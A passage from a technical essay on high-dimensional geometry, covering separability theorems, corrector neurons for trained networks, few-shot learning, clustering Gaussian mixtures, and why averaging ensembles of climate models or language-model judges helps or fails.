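A second hyperplane makes it possible to separate a point from far more others. Suppose a random point in 100 dimensions must be separated from 7 × 10¹⁶ others, and a hyperplane cuts it off at 0.71 of the radius. About 31 of the others will be on the same side as the point. A second hyperplane, perpendicular to the first, can remove up to 99 points in general position, so the two together fail with a probability below 5 in a billion. One hyperplane at that distance is guaranteed to work with 99% probability only for up to about 2 × 10¹³ points.

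### Kůrková's objection

Věra Kůrková has objected that many such results assume independent draws from very simple distributions, such as the Gaussian or the uniform, and that real data are nothing like this. In their 2020 review, Gorban and colleagues agree about real data but reply that the theorems need much weaker assumptions. The points can come from different distributions, depend on one another somewhat, and be unbounded if extreme values are rare enough. Most versions still require that no small region has a large probability. They concede that a general theory for dependent data does not exist yet.

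Under the weaker assumption that the data are log-concave, the number of points the theorem allows grows only as exp(a√d), for some constant a, instead of exponentially in d. Squaring the number of points therefore takes four times the dimension, compared with twice the dimension for points in a ball. Some log-concave data do have this slower rate. If the coordinates are independent and exponentially distributed, one unusually large coordinate can spoil the separation of a pair x and y. It is enough for that coordinate to be about 0.7√d in x and 2.1√d in y, which has a probability of very roughly e^(−2.8√d).

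In another theorem from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, the points can form any clusters, and each point is then moved to a random place within a distance ε. The number of separable points again grows exponentially with d, but slowly when ε is small. I calculate from its formula that a million points in a ball of radius 1, moved by up to 0.1, need about 25,000 dimensions to be separable with 99% probability.

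The same paper examined real clusters using LFW, a data set from the earlier table of dimension estimates. LFW contains 13,233 face photos of 5,749 well-known people, which a network called FaceNet had turned into vectors. The paper whitened the 57 principal components with the most variance, then counted the photos that Fisher's formula failed to separate.

| Threshold α | Not separable from all other photos | Not separable from photos of other people |
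|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,058 (31%) | 55 (0.4%) |
| 0.9 | 751 (5.7%) | 13 (0.1%) |
| 0.99 | 10 (0.08%) | 5 (0.04%) |

Most of the failures at low thresholds are between photos of the same person, which FaceNet is trained to place close together. These pairs make the data behave as if it had far fewer dimensions. With vectors scaled to length 1 and α = 0.8, about one pair in 13,000 fails, whereas uniform points on a sphere in 57 dimensions would fail about once in 40 trillion pairs. The failure rates match those of spheres with 14 to 27 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on whether pairs of the same person are counted. Some of the failures at α = 0.99 came from two pairs of identical pictures labelled with different names.

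In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues move further towards Kůrková's position. They drop the assumption of a smooth distribution and prove new theorems for data made of many dense clusters, on the grounds that the observable world consists of distinct things.

### Correcting a trained model's mistakes

Retraining a large network to fix one mistake takes a lot of computation and can introduce new mistakes. Gorban and colleagues propose leaving the network unchanged and adding a corrector, a single artificial neuron that takes the network's internal activations as input. The neuron compares one dot product with a threshold to test whether the activations fall beyond a hyperplane that separates a known mistake from other inputs. If they do, the corrector overrides the network's answer. Removing the corrector restores the original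 system.

Gorban and colleagues tested this on VGG-11, an image-recognition network of the mid-2010s, which they trained to detect pedestrians on 114,000 pictures with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. The corrector took a layer of 4,096 activations as input and removed false positives, which are detections where no pedestrian is present. Without whitening, a corrector for one false positive also rejected 2.1% of the 114,000 genuine pedestrians on average. After whitening the first 50 principal components, they tested correctors for 25 false positives one at a time, and none rejected a genuine pedestrian.

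Removing 25 false positives with one neuron was harder. The separation was imperfect with 50 components but perfect with more than 87, probably because the hyperplane has to move towards the origin. If m mistakes have unrelated directions, their average is about 1/√m as long as each mistake. *Blessing of dimensionality* derives the same factor for the hyperplane's distance from the origin, so with 25 mistakes the hyperplane lies at a fifth of the radius.

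In 87 whitened dimensions, a fifth of the radius is less than two standard deviations from the mean. If the data were Gaussian, about 3% of the genuine pedestrians, or some 3,500 pictures, would lie beyond the hyperplane. The corrector rejected none of them, so the real mistakes must have had something in common or lain further out than the pedestrians. The theorem in *Blessing of dimensionality* covers the first case, because its bound need not get worse as the number of mistakes grows if they are positively correlated.

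Those tests measured the damage on the network's own training pictures. Results on street videos were more mixed. In a video from Nottingham with 2,896 true detections and 189 false ones, a corrector built with a support vector machine removed 13 false detections without losing any true ones, but it lost more true detections as the number of mistakes to be removed grew. On the INRIA test set, it removed all 31 false detections and lost one of 490 true ones. On a video from ETH Zurich, it removed 9 false detections and lost 118 of 4,288 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is worse than about 13 missed pedestrians.

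High dimension also limits what a corrector can do. A new random point almost never falls beyond the hyperplane, which protects the network's correct answers but also means that the corrector will miss any new mistake unlike the ones it was built from. It is therefore useful only if similar mistakes recur. There is some evidence that they do, since Fisher correctors removed considerably more false positives from the Nottingham video than the number used to build them.

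### Learning a class from a few examples

*Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes memorising a few given items from learning a new class. Memorising requires only a hyperplane that separates those items from the rest. To learn a new class, the hyperplane must also capture unseen members of the class and leave the system's answers about everything else unchanged.

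Their rule averages the m examples of the new class, draws a hyperplane perpendicular to this average at a distance θ from the origin, and gives the new label to everything beyond it. They assume that the class lies in a ball of radius v around some centre and that neither the class nor the older data are too densely packed anywhere. In many dimensions the examples' deviations from the centre are nearly perpendicular to one another, so averaging shrinks them, and the average lies only about v/√m from the centre.

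Suppose the older data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the new class fills a ball of radius 0.5 whose centre is 0.6 from the origin. With five examples in 1,000 dimensions and θ = 0.2, the formulas guarantee that the rule misses at most about one new item in a million and mislabels even fewer old ones. In 100 dimensions, the best error rate they can guarantee is roughly one in five for both new and old items. The paper has no experiments, but the rule closely resembles prototypical networks, a 2017 method that already worked well in practice.

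Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied the same averaging rule with two new classes, assigning each new item to the class with the nearer average. The case with one example per class shows why dimension matters. Let R be the typical distance of an item from its class centre, the same for both classes, and let the centres be sR apart. A new item from class a is at a squared distance of about 2R² from the example of its own class and (2 + s²)R² from the other. The difference, s²R², has to exceed the random variation in these distances. That variation comes from dot products between different items' deviations from their class centres and is about 2R²/√D, where D is the effective dimension of the class.

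Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the general formula. The error rate for items of class a is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

SNR = ½ (s² + b/m) / √(1/(mD) + u_b/m + u_a)

Here s² is the signal, m is the number of examples per class, and b is R_b²/R_a² − 1, which is negative if class a is the more spread out of the two. The terms u_a and u_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. This variation is the most harmful kind, because more examples do not reduce u_a. If the classes are equally large and vary only in other directions, the formula simplifies to ½s²√(mD). For centres half a radius apart, the error rates are:

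| Effective dimension D | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 19% |
| 50 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 0.004% |

In this case five times the effective dimension is worth as much as five times the examples.

Li and colleagues report that the formula agreed well with measured errors for one, two and five examples. They tested it on pairs of objects from a set of 1,000 that the image network ResNet50 had not learned, and on recordings from macaque visual cortex. More complicated classifiers, including support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules, did no better than simple averaging.

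*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the theory to networks that had to recognise abstract relations in pictures, including rules they had not met in training, and found that it predicted their errors too. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) used brain scans of people looking at pictures. They found that differences in accuracy between regions of the visual cortex came from the distance between class centres, whereas across most layers of artificial networks they came from effective dimension. High dimension can therefore make few-shot learning work, but the human visual system seems to rely more on the distance between class centres.

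High dimension can also make classes harder to separate. Li and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a hyperplane has to divide many known classes into two arbitrary groups without cutting through any of them. With N neurons, this is possible for up to about N(1 + 1/R²)/D classes, where R is now the size of a class relative to the distance between centres and D is a closely related measure of its dimension. For 2,000 neurons and R = 1, the limit is about 200 classes if D is 20, but only 40 if D is 100. In trained ResNets, both R and D fall from the early layers to the last, and the number of classes that a hyperplane can divide rises.

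## Sorting points drawn from a mixture of groups

Few-shot learning starts from labelled examples. Sorting points drawn from a mixture, a distribution made of several component distributions, is harder because a program has to work out which points belong together without labels. High dimension can help in two largely unrelated ways. If many coordinates differ slightly between the groups, the program can identify the groups from the distances between points. It can also identify them from averages of products of coordinates, even in some cases where the distances are not enough.

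### A small difference in every coordinate

Suppose two groups of equal size lie in d dimensions. Within each group the coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the two centres differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. Even someone who knows both centres is wrong 40% of the time when guessing a point's group from one coordinate by choosing the nearer centre.

Let Δ be the distance between the centres, so that Δ² = 0.5² × d = 0.25d. The squared distance between two points of the same group has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), as for any pair of standard Gaussian vectors. For two points from different groups, the difference in each coordinate still has variance 2, but its mean is 0.5 instead of 0, so its square has mean 2.25 and variance 10. The squared distance between these points therefore has mean 2.25d = 2d + Δ² and standard deviation √(10d), slightly more than √(8d).

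| Dimension d | Squared distance within a group | Squared distance between groups | Gap, in within-group standard deviations | Chance that a pair from different groups is closer than a pair from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 ± 28 | 225 ± 32 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 ± 89 | 2,250 ± 100 | 2.8 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 ± 283 | 22,500 ± 316 | 8.8 | about 2 in a billion |

The mean squared distance between groups is 12.5% above the mean within groups in every row. In 100 dimensions the relative spread of the squared distances is 14%, which hides the difference. In 10,000 dimensions the spread is 1.4%, and the difference is obvious. The claim that group structure makes nearest-neighbour search useful again in high dimensions relies on the same gap.

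Sorting a whole data set by distance is harder than comparing two pairs, because a large set contains many pairs with unusual distances. For 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, a single cutoff near 21,200 has a better than 90% chance of putting all 4,950 pairs on the correct side. For 10,000 points, which form 50 million pairs, a 99% chance of doing this requires about 22,000 dimensions.

### The d^(1/4) threshold

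Comparing pairs works when the gap Δ² is several times larger than the noise, which is about √(8d). So Δ² has to grow like √d, and Δ like d^(1/4). In the example Δ is 0.5√d, which grows faster, so the groups become easier to tell apart as d increases.

Arora and Kannan (2005), in *Learning mixtures of separated nonspherical Gaussians*, reach the same threshold geometrically. They split the path between two points in different groups into three steps, from the first point to its centre, then to the other centre, then to the second point. In many dimensions these steps are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the points is about the sum of the squared lengths of the steps. If R is the typical distance of a point from its centre and Δ is the distance between the centres, this sum is about 2R² + Δ², compared with 2R² for two points in the same group.

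Someone who knows the centres can sort the points at a much smaller Δ, because only a point's position along the line joining the centres matters. The noise along that line has variance 1 in any number of dimensions. Assigning a point to the nearer centre fails only when this noise moves it more than Δ/2 towards the other centre. The table shows the Δ that each method needs for a 1% error rate. When comparing pairs, an error means that a pair from different groups is closer than a pair from the same group.

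| Dimension d | Δ needed when comparing pairs | Δ needed when the centres are known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 30.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 96.6 | 4.7 |

The distance between two points includes noise from all d coordinates, while a point's position along a line includes noise from only one direction.

Extra dimensions therefore help pair comparisons only if they carry enough information about the groups. Suppose 100 coordinates differ by 0.5 between the groups and all the others have the same distribution in both. Then the distance Δ between the centres stays at 5 however many coordinates we add. The gap between same-group and different-group distances is 0.9 standard deviations with the 100 useful coordinates alone, 0.3 with 1,000 coordinates in total, and 0.09 with 10,000. With known centres, the error rate is 0.6% in all three cases. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant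 Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) call the dependence on dimension unnatural because irrelevant coordinates do not make the groups any less separable.

### Algorithms that find the groups

Dasgupta's *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians* (1999) gave the first algorithm that provably finds the centres of a Gaussian mixture. Its main theorem covers centres more than 0.5√d apart, in units of the largest standard deviation, so the two-group example lies exactly on the boundary.

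In many dimensions, almost no points lie near a group's centre, so it is hard to find the centre by looking for the place where the points are densest. About one Gaussian point in 10¹⁵ lies within half the typical radius in 100 dimensions, compared with about one in 110 in 10 dimensions. Dasgupta therefore projects the data onto a random subspace with few dimensions. This shrinks the distance Δ between centres by the same factor as the typical radius, so groups that were 0.5√d apart are still about half a typical radius apart.

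The size of the subspace depends on the number of groups, K, and not on the number of points. For ten groups with centres √d apart, his bound gives 66 dimensions at 99% confidence, whether the data has 1,000 dimensions or a million. The projection preserves the distances between centres but, unlike a Johnson–Lindenstrauss map, does not need to preserve the distances between individual points. In the small space, the algorithm picks the point in the most crowded region as a centre, removes the points around it, and repeats. It then averages the points it found near each centre, using their coordinates in the original space.

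Arora and Kannan lowered the required separation to about d^(1/4). Their method for spherical groups starts with the closest pair of points in the data set. It draws a ball around one of them, with a radius slightly larger than the distance between them, and treats all the points inside as one group. It then removes that group and repeats the process on the remaining points.

This procedure can even separate two groups with the same centre. Suppose one group has standard deviation 1 in every direction and the other 1.1, in 10,000 dimensions. Squared distances are about 20,000 within the tighter group, 22,100 between the groups and 24,200 within the wider one. Points in the wider group are closer to points in the tighter group than to one another, so a method that linked each point to its nearest neighbours would fail. The ball method removes the tighter group first, leaving the wider one.

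Dasgupta and Schulman (2007), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of EM for Mixtures of Separated, Spherical Gaussians*, analysed expectation-maximisation (EM), the method most people use in practice. EM alternates between estimating each point's group from the current centres and recomputing the centres from those estimates. It often gets stuck at a poor answer. Dasgupta and Schulman proved that a two-round version finds spherical groups when d is much larger than ln K and the groups have a separation of about d^(1/4).

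Vempala and Wang removed the dependence on d for spherical groups in 2002 by choosing the subspace from the data. Within each group, the variance is 1 in every direction. In the whole mixture, the variance is larger along any direction in which the centres differ. For two groups of equal weight, the variance is 1 + Δ²/4 along the line between the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Projecting onto the top K principal components therefore keeps the centres apart while discarding most of the noise.

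For example, take two groups with Δ = 5 in 10,000 dimensions. The mean squared distance is 20,000 within a group and 20,025 between groups, with a standard deviation of 283, so the difference is too small to sort points by comparing pairs. After projection onto a plane containing both centres, the means are 4 and 29, with a within-group standard deviation of 4. Repeating the threshold argument in K dimensions gives a required separation of about K^(1/4).

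The program has to estimate the plane from a finite sample, and sampling noise also creates directions of large variance. Standard results on large random matrices imply that the line between the centres begins to stand out from this noise when Δ²/4 exceeds √(d/n), where n is the number of points. Here that takes more than 256 points. With 100,000 points, the estimated line is within about 8° of the true one.

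*Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* (Belkin and Sinha, 2010) lists the separation each algorithm requires. The last column gives the value of each formula for 10,000 dimensions and ten groups, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Required separation | Value for d = 10,000, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | √d | 100 |
| Dasgupta and Schulman | d^(1/4) | 10 |
| Arora and Kannan | d^(1/4) | 10 |
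| Vempala and Wang | K^(1/4) | 1.8 |

Some of the proofs have large constants. For unit-variance spheres in 10,000 dimensions, Arora and Kannan's formal condition requires a separation of at least 447. The formulas show how the difficulty grows but are a poor guide to the separation a given data set needs.

Principal component analysis also fails for some shapes. If two flat groups lie close together like parallel pancakes, the data can vary most along the pancakes, not between them. Rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1 doesn't help, because then there is no widest direction to find. Brubaker and Vempala solve this by giving points near the middle more weight after the rescaling. If one group is larger, the weighted mean moves towards it. If the groups are equal, the weighted variance shrinks least along the line between their centres.

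For example, if each point's first coordinate is 1 or −1 and its second is uniform between −√3 and √3, both coordinates have variance 1. Moving every point to distance 1 from the origin changes the variances to about 0.60 and 0.40, so the direction that separates the groups now has the larger variance. For two groups, the method needs a separation in some direction comparable to the standard deviation in that direction. Anderson, Bafna, Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2024) developed a counterpart to Vempala and Wang's projection for Gaussian groups of any shape.

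### More groups than dimensions

In 2010, Kalai, Moitra and Valiant gave algorithms that work even when the centres are arbitrarily close together. They report that the data and computation needed grow polynomially with every parameter except the number of groups, for which exponential growth is unavoidable. Their hard example is two mixtures on a line that have very different groups but almost the same overall distribution. Researchers then asked whether such cases are typical in many dimensions.

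Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *Learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians*, showed that they are not. Their method uses moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, and needs no minimum separation. For groups with variance 1, the idea runs as follows:

1. Average the product of every pair of coordinates over all the points, and subtract the contribution of the noise, which is 1 for each coordinate multiplied by itself. What remains is a d × d table that depends only on the centres and the sizes of the groups.
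2. Change coordinates in the space spanned by the centres so that this table becomes the identity matrix. The centres, suitably rescaled, are then perpendicular to one another, but their orientation is still unknown.
3. Average the products of three coordinates, subtract the noise again, and combine the results along a random direction into a single table. The rescaled centres are its eigenvectors, which standard software can compute.

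The second step requires that no centre is a linear combination of the others, so there can be at most d groups. It also needs far more data when the centres come close to violating this condition.

*The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) handles mixtures of more than d groups when all the groups have the same known covariance matrix. The method scales each centre to length 1 and replaces it with the list of all products of a fixed number, two or more, of its coordinates. These lists can be linearly independent even if the centres are not. For example, three unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120° are linearly dependent, because a plane has only two dimensions, but their lists of products (x², xy, y²) are linearly independent.

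| Dimension d | Products of two coordinates | Products of three coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 220 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 171,700 |

The number of products limits how many groups the method can handle. There are on the order of d² pairs and d³ triples, so with long enough products the number of groups can be any fixed power of d. In one dimension there is only one product of each length, so longer products don't raise the limit.

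Anderson and colleagues recover the centres by drawing a Poisson-distributed number of points from the mixture and adding them together. Because the total number is Poisson, the numbers of points from each group are independent. The sum is therefore a combination of the centres with independent random coefficients, plus noise, and algorithms for independent component analysis can recover the centres from such sums. The bound on the sample size is polynomial but can be enormous. When the method uses products of two coordinates, the bound is a polynomial in K¹⁶.

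They also proved that the problem is harder in low dimensions. If k² points are placed at random in a d-dimensional unit cube, then with high probability two disjoint subsets of them can serve as the centres of two mixtures of unit-variance Gaussians whose distributions differ by less than e^(−C(k/log k)^(1/d)), for some constant C. For 10,000 points, the exponent is about −22C in one dimension and −1.4C in ten. To tell two such distributions apart reliably, any algorithm needs a number of samples at least comparable to the inverse of the difference.

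Ge, Huang and Kakade (2015), in *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians in High Dimensions*, removed the requirement of a common covariance matrix. They start with a worst-case mixture and nudge its centres and covariances by small random amounts. If d is at least a constant times K², a polynomial number of samples is almost always enough to learn the nudged mixture. This covers groups that share a centre and differ only in shape. The number of samples needed grows as the nudges get smaller, so the result is of little use for a nearly degenerate mixture.

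Anderson and colleagues attribute their "blessing of dimensionality" to anti-concentration, meaning that a random nudge rarely lands close to a bad configuration. Their result does not depend on distances being nearly equal. More dimensions help because they provide more moments to measure and more ways for the centres to be independent.

### What the data allow and what fast algorithms achieve

A sample can contain enough information to identify the groups even when no fast algorithm can find them, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. Exact K-means divides n points into K groups in the way that minimizes the total squared distance from the points to their group averages. Trying every division would find the best one, but the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm that always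 solves it.

*Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) compares the two limits when d is at least n. Up to constant factors, exact K-means does better than guessing once Δ² exceeds the larger of log K and √(dK log K / n). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best known fast algorithms need Δ² of about the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √d. The table gives both thresholds for 10,000 points in 100,000 dimensions.

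| Number of groups K | Δ² that exact K-means needs | Δ² that fast algorithms need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 32 |
| 100 | 68 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 316 |

With two groups, the thresholds differ only by a constant. The gap between them is widest near K = √n, here 100 groups. Beyond that, the fast threshold stays at √d, which is the d^(1/4) rule for comparing pairs. With that many groups, no known fast method improves on comparing distances by more than logarithmic factors.

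The evidence that no fast method can do so comes from low-degree polynomials, formulas that add and multiply entries of the data with a limited number of factors in each product. Even and colleagues proved that polynomials of degree about log n cannot predict whether two points share a group noticeably better than guessing when Δ² is well below the fast threshold. Many standard algorithms behave like such polynomials, but this does not rule out all fast algorithms. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, report that the standard conjecture linking the failure of low-degree polynomials to the failure of all fast algorithms has been disproved. They still regard such failures as among the strongest evidence available.

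The gap also exists when there are more points than dimensions. In *Computational lower bounds in latent models*, Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) extended the result down to dimensions of about (log n)⁵. They found a gap whenever d exceeds n log K / K² and the groups are not too small. For a million points in 100 groups, the first condition requires more than about 460 dimensions.

The same paper covers data in which only s of the coordinates differ between groups. If the difference is spread evenly over those s coordinates, a fast algorithm can pick the coordinates with the largest overall size and cluster the points using only those. With two groups, 1,000 points and 100 useful coordinates out of a million, this lowers the required Δ² from about 64 to about 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. An exhaustive search over coordinates and groupings would need only about 1.6, since it can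 look for the useful coordinates and the groups together, while the fast algorithm has to pick coordinates before it identifies the groups.

With enough data, the gap nearly disappears. Liu and Li found a fast algorithm that works when Δ² is only slightly larger than log K, but the number of points it needs is a large, unspecified power of dK. The two most recent papers are about how many points are necessary when there are more groups than dimensions.

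Principal component analysis can then fail completely. If one group is centred at distance Δ from the origin in each direction along every coordinate axis, there are 2d groups and the variance is 1 + Δ²/d in every direction, so no direction stands out. Carpentier and Verzelen's October paper constructs harder cases from an error-correcting code, with the number of groups K proportional to (d + 1)^m for a whole number m. The moments of these data match those of fair coin tosses up to order 2m + 1. When the centres are only slightly further apart than the statistical limit, low-degree polynomials need at least about K²d^(3/2) points, whereas earlier results gave dK².

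Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, determine how many points are needed for low-degree polynomials to recover the groups when the centres are random Gaussian vectors, for almost all combinations of K and d. Let q be the smallest whole number for which d^(q/2) is at least K. If Δ grows more slowly than any power of K, about K²d^(q/2) points are needed. For 100,000 groups in 10,000 dimensions, q is 3 and the formula gives 10¹⁶ points. Without limits on computation, about 10⁸ would be enough.

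The condition on q resembles the count of products in Anderson and colleagues' method. A moment of order q can identify the groups only if d^(q/2) is at least the number of groups, because otherwise chance resemblances between the centres obscure the signal. Each additional dimension makes lower-order moments, which take fewer points to estimate, more informative. Carpentier and Verzelen conjecture that K³d points, or 10¹⁹ in this example, are enough for any arrangement of the centres.

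## Averaging many predictions

In high dimensions, almost no points of a mixture lie near the centre of their own group. This makes the centres hard to find, but it helps when combining predictions. The average of many predictions lies near the centre of the cloud they form, where there are no individual predictions, and it is usually closer to the truth than almost all of them.

### Why the average is closer

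Let a prediction be a vector of d numbers, such as the temperatures at d places on a map. Suppose that the truth and the M members of an ensemble are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ² in every coordinate. In each coordinate, the difference between a member and the truth has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The average of the members has variance σ²/M, so its difference from the truth has variance σ² + σ²/M. Adding up the coordinates gives

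mean squared error of one member = 2σ²d

mean squared error of the average = σ²d(1 + 1/M)

Taking square roots gives the average an error √((1 + 1/M)/2) times a single member's. Averaging two members reduces the error by 13%, and averaging ten reduces it by 26%. The reduction approaches 29% as M grows but can't exceed it, because the truth lies about σ√d from the centre.

The dimension d cancels out of this ratio, so averaging lowers the expected squared error by the same proportion in one dimension as in a thousand. High dimension makes the gain appear in nearly every single case. Suppose the ensemble is so large that its average sits at the centre. A member then beats the average only if the truth lies more than halfway towards that member, measured along the line from the centre. Halfway is a distance of about σ√d/2, while the truth's position along the line has a standard deviation of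 only σ. For Gaussian vectors the chances are:

| Dimension d | Chance that the average is closer to the truth than a given member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 25 | 99% |
| 100 | all but about 1 in 800,000 |

A weaker guarantee holds for any predictions and any truth. Write each member's error as its deviation from the average plus the error of the average, and multiply out the square. The cross terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero, which leaves

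average squared error of the members = squared error of the average + average squared deviation of the members from their average

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. A climate scientist's blog post, *why multi model mean is so good* (2010), derived it again and illustrated it with two models that predict (1, 3) and (3, 1) when the truth is (0, 0). Both models are too high in both coordinates, so no errors cancel. Each has a squared error of 10, but their average, (2, 2), has a squared error of 8.

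### Climate models

Climate scientists often find that the average of many models matches observations better than most or all of the individual models, with an error about 30% below the median model's. Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality*, explained this figure with the geometry above, assuming only that the observations and the models are independent draws from the same distribution. He tested the explanation on 17 models from CMIP5, an international collection of climate simulations, for which the formula predicts an error 27% below the median model's.

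In his 2021 paper, Christiansen tested further predictions on the daily weather maps described earlier, on 45 CMIP5 models, and on 100 runs of one model that differ only in their starting conditions. In high dimensions, two members should lie √2 times as far from each other as from the average. Subtracting a third member from both should give two differences with a correlation of 1/2. Replacing one of the two members with the average should raise this to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table gives the measured means and standard deviations.

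| Data | Distance between members ÷ distance to average | Correlation for two members (predicted 0.50) | Correlation for a member and the average (predicted 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily temperature, 66 days | 1.42 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Daily precipitation, 66 days | 1.43 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| Monthly temperature, 45 models | 1.42 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.64 ± 0.12 |

The distance ratios are weak evidence of high dimension because they are almost guaranteed. For any M points in any dimension, the mean squared distance between pairs is exactly 2M/(M − 1) times the mean squared distance to their average. With 66 points, the square root of this factor is 1.42. The average correlations are also a weak test, because they stay near 0.5 and 0.71 at every dimension in Christiansen's simulations with random vectors. The spread of the correlations shows whether the dimension is high,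 and it is substantial for the 45 models. The 100 runs of one model fit the high-dimensional pattern better, with correlations of 0.49 ± 0.07 and 0.70 ± 0.04 for one of the two variables he examined.

The correlations are more informative when the observations replace the third member, because the differences are then the models' errors. If the models were scattered around the truth, their errors would be nearly perpendicular and their correlation close to zero. Many studies have found correlations around 1/2, which supports Christiansen's assumption that the truth is like one more member.

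He also predicted that the average of M ensemble members would have a mean squared value per coordinate of μ² + σ²/M, where μ² is the part that all members share. He checked this on yearly Northern Hemisphere temperatures from 1961 to 2005, and the fit was excellent. By his estimates of μ² and σ², the second term falls below 5% of the first with 12 runs of the single model, but only with 68 members in the multi-model ensemble, whose members differ more.

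Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, extended the error formula to models with a shared bias B and a variance different from that of the observations. The average's squared error per coordinate is then B² + σ_obs² + σ_mod²/M, which matches how the error fell as he averaged more of the 45 models. For yearly global means, however, the observations lay closer to the centre of the ensemble than a typical model did. He attributes this to modellers tuning their models to match large-scale averages.

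The blog post *because the stakes are so low* (2018) objected that CMIP ensembles behave as if they had only about 3 to 11 effective dimensions, and that the average performs well even if the truth does not come from the same distribution as the models. Christiansen's measurements partly support the first objection. The angles between the 45 models vary by 0.28 radians and their lengths by 18%, which imply about 13 and 16 effective dimensions, well below the 25 to 100 he gives for most climate data. With 13 effective dimensions, the average beats a given member about 95% of the time. The second objection is correct for the comparison with the average member, which follows from the identity. But the 30% figure requires the members' spread to account for about half of their squared error, which the identity doesn't guarantee.

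Beating every member is harder. Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, gives each simulator i a constant bias b_i and adds independent errors of variance σ² at every pixel. With very many pixels, simulator i does at least as well as the average only if

b_i² + σ² ≤ b̄² + σ²/M

where b̄ is the average bias. If every bias is smaller than σ in size, no simulator meets this condition once M is large, even if all the biases have the same sign. In Rougier's simulations with 42 simulators and only 22 pixels, the average beat all of them at least 94% of the time in each of 30 sets of biases that satisfied the condition. He warns that an average of possible climates may not itself be a possible climate, which makes it less suitable as input for regional models.

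### Errors that members share

Rougier's simulators make independent errors at each pixel. In practice, members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes. Suppose each member's error has mean 0 and variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

(Mv + M(M − 1)ρv)/M² = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

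With ρ = 0.6 and M = 10, the expected squared error of the average is 0.64v, compared with 0.1v for independent errors. With 100 members it is still 0.604v. The climate result is the special case v = 2σ² and ρ = 1/2, which gives σ²(1 + 1/M). With that correlation, Rougier's limit on the biases falls from σ to about 0.7σ.

For error vectors in many dimensions, ρ is approximately the cosine of the angle between two members' errors. Independent errors are nearly perpendicular. Extra dimensions make the formula more accurate in each individual case but do not lower ρ, so ensemble methods try to make their members different.

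In 1990, Hansen and Salamon trained several neural networks on different subsets of the data. Leo Breiman's bagging (1996) trains each model on a random resample of the data, and his random forests (2001) average many randomised decision trees. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised in 2017, train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the outputs. The different starting weights are often enough to make the networks' errors partly independent.

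Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that adding members never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable. Squared error is convex, but a classifier's error rate is not, so adding members can raise it. The majority of 11 independent voters is right 75% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Mattei and Garreau saw both effects in a network that distinguished melanomas from harmless growths. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others, with no clear trend overall.

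### How often language models fail together

Different large language models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

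Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of M judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the judges reduces variance as much as averaging 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) independent judges. The average correlation here was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would reach about 94%.

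Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

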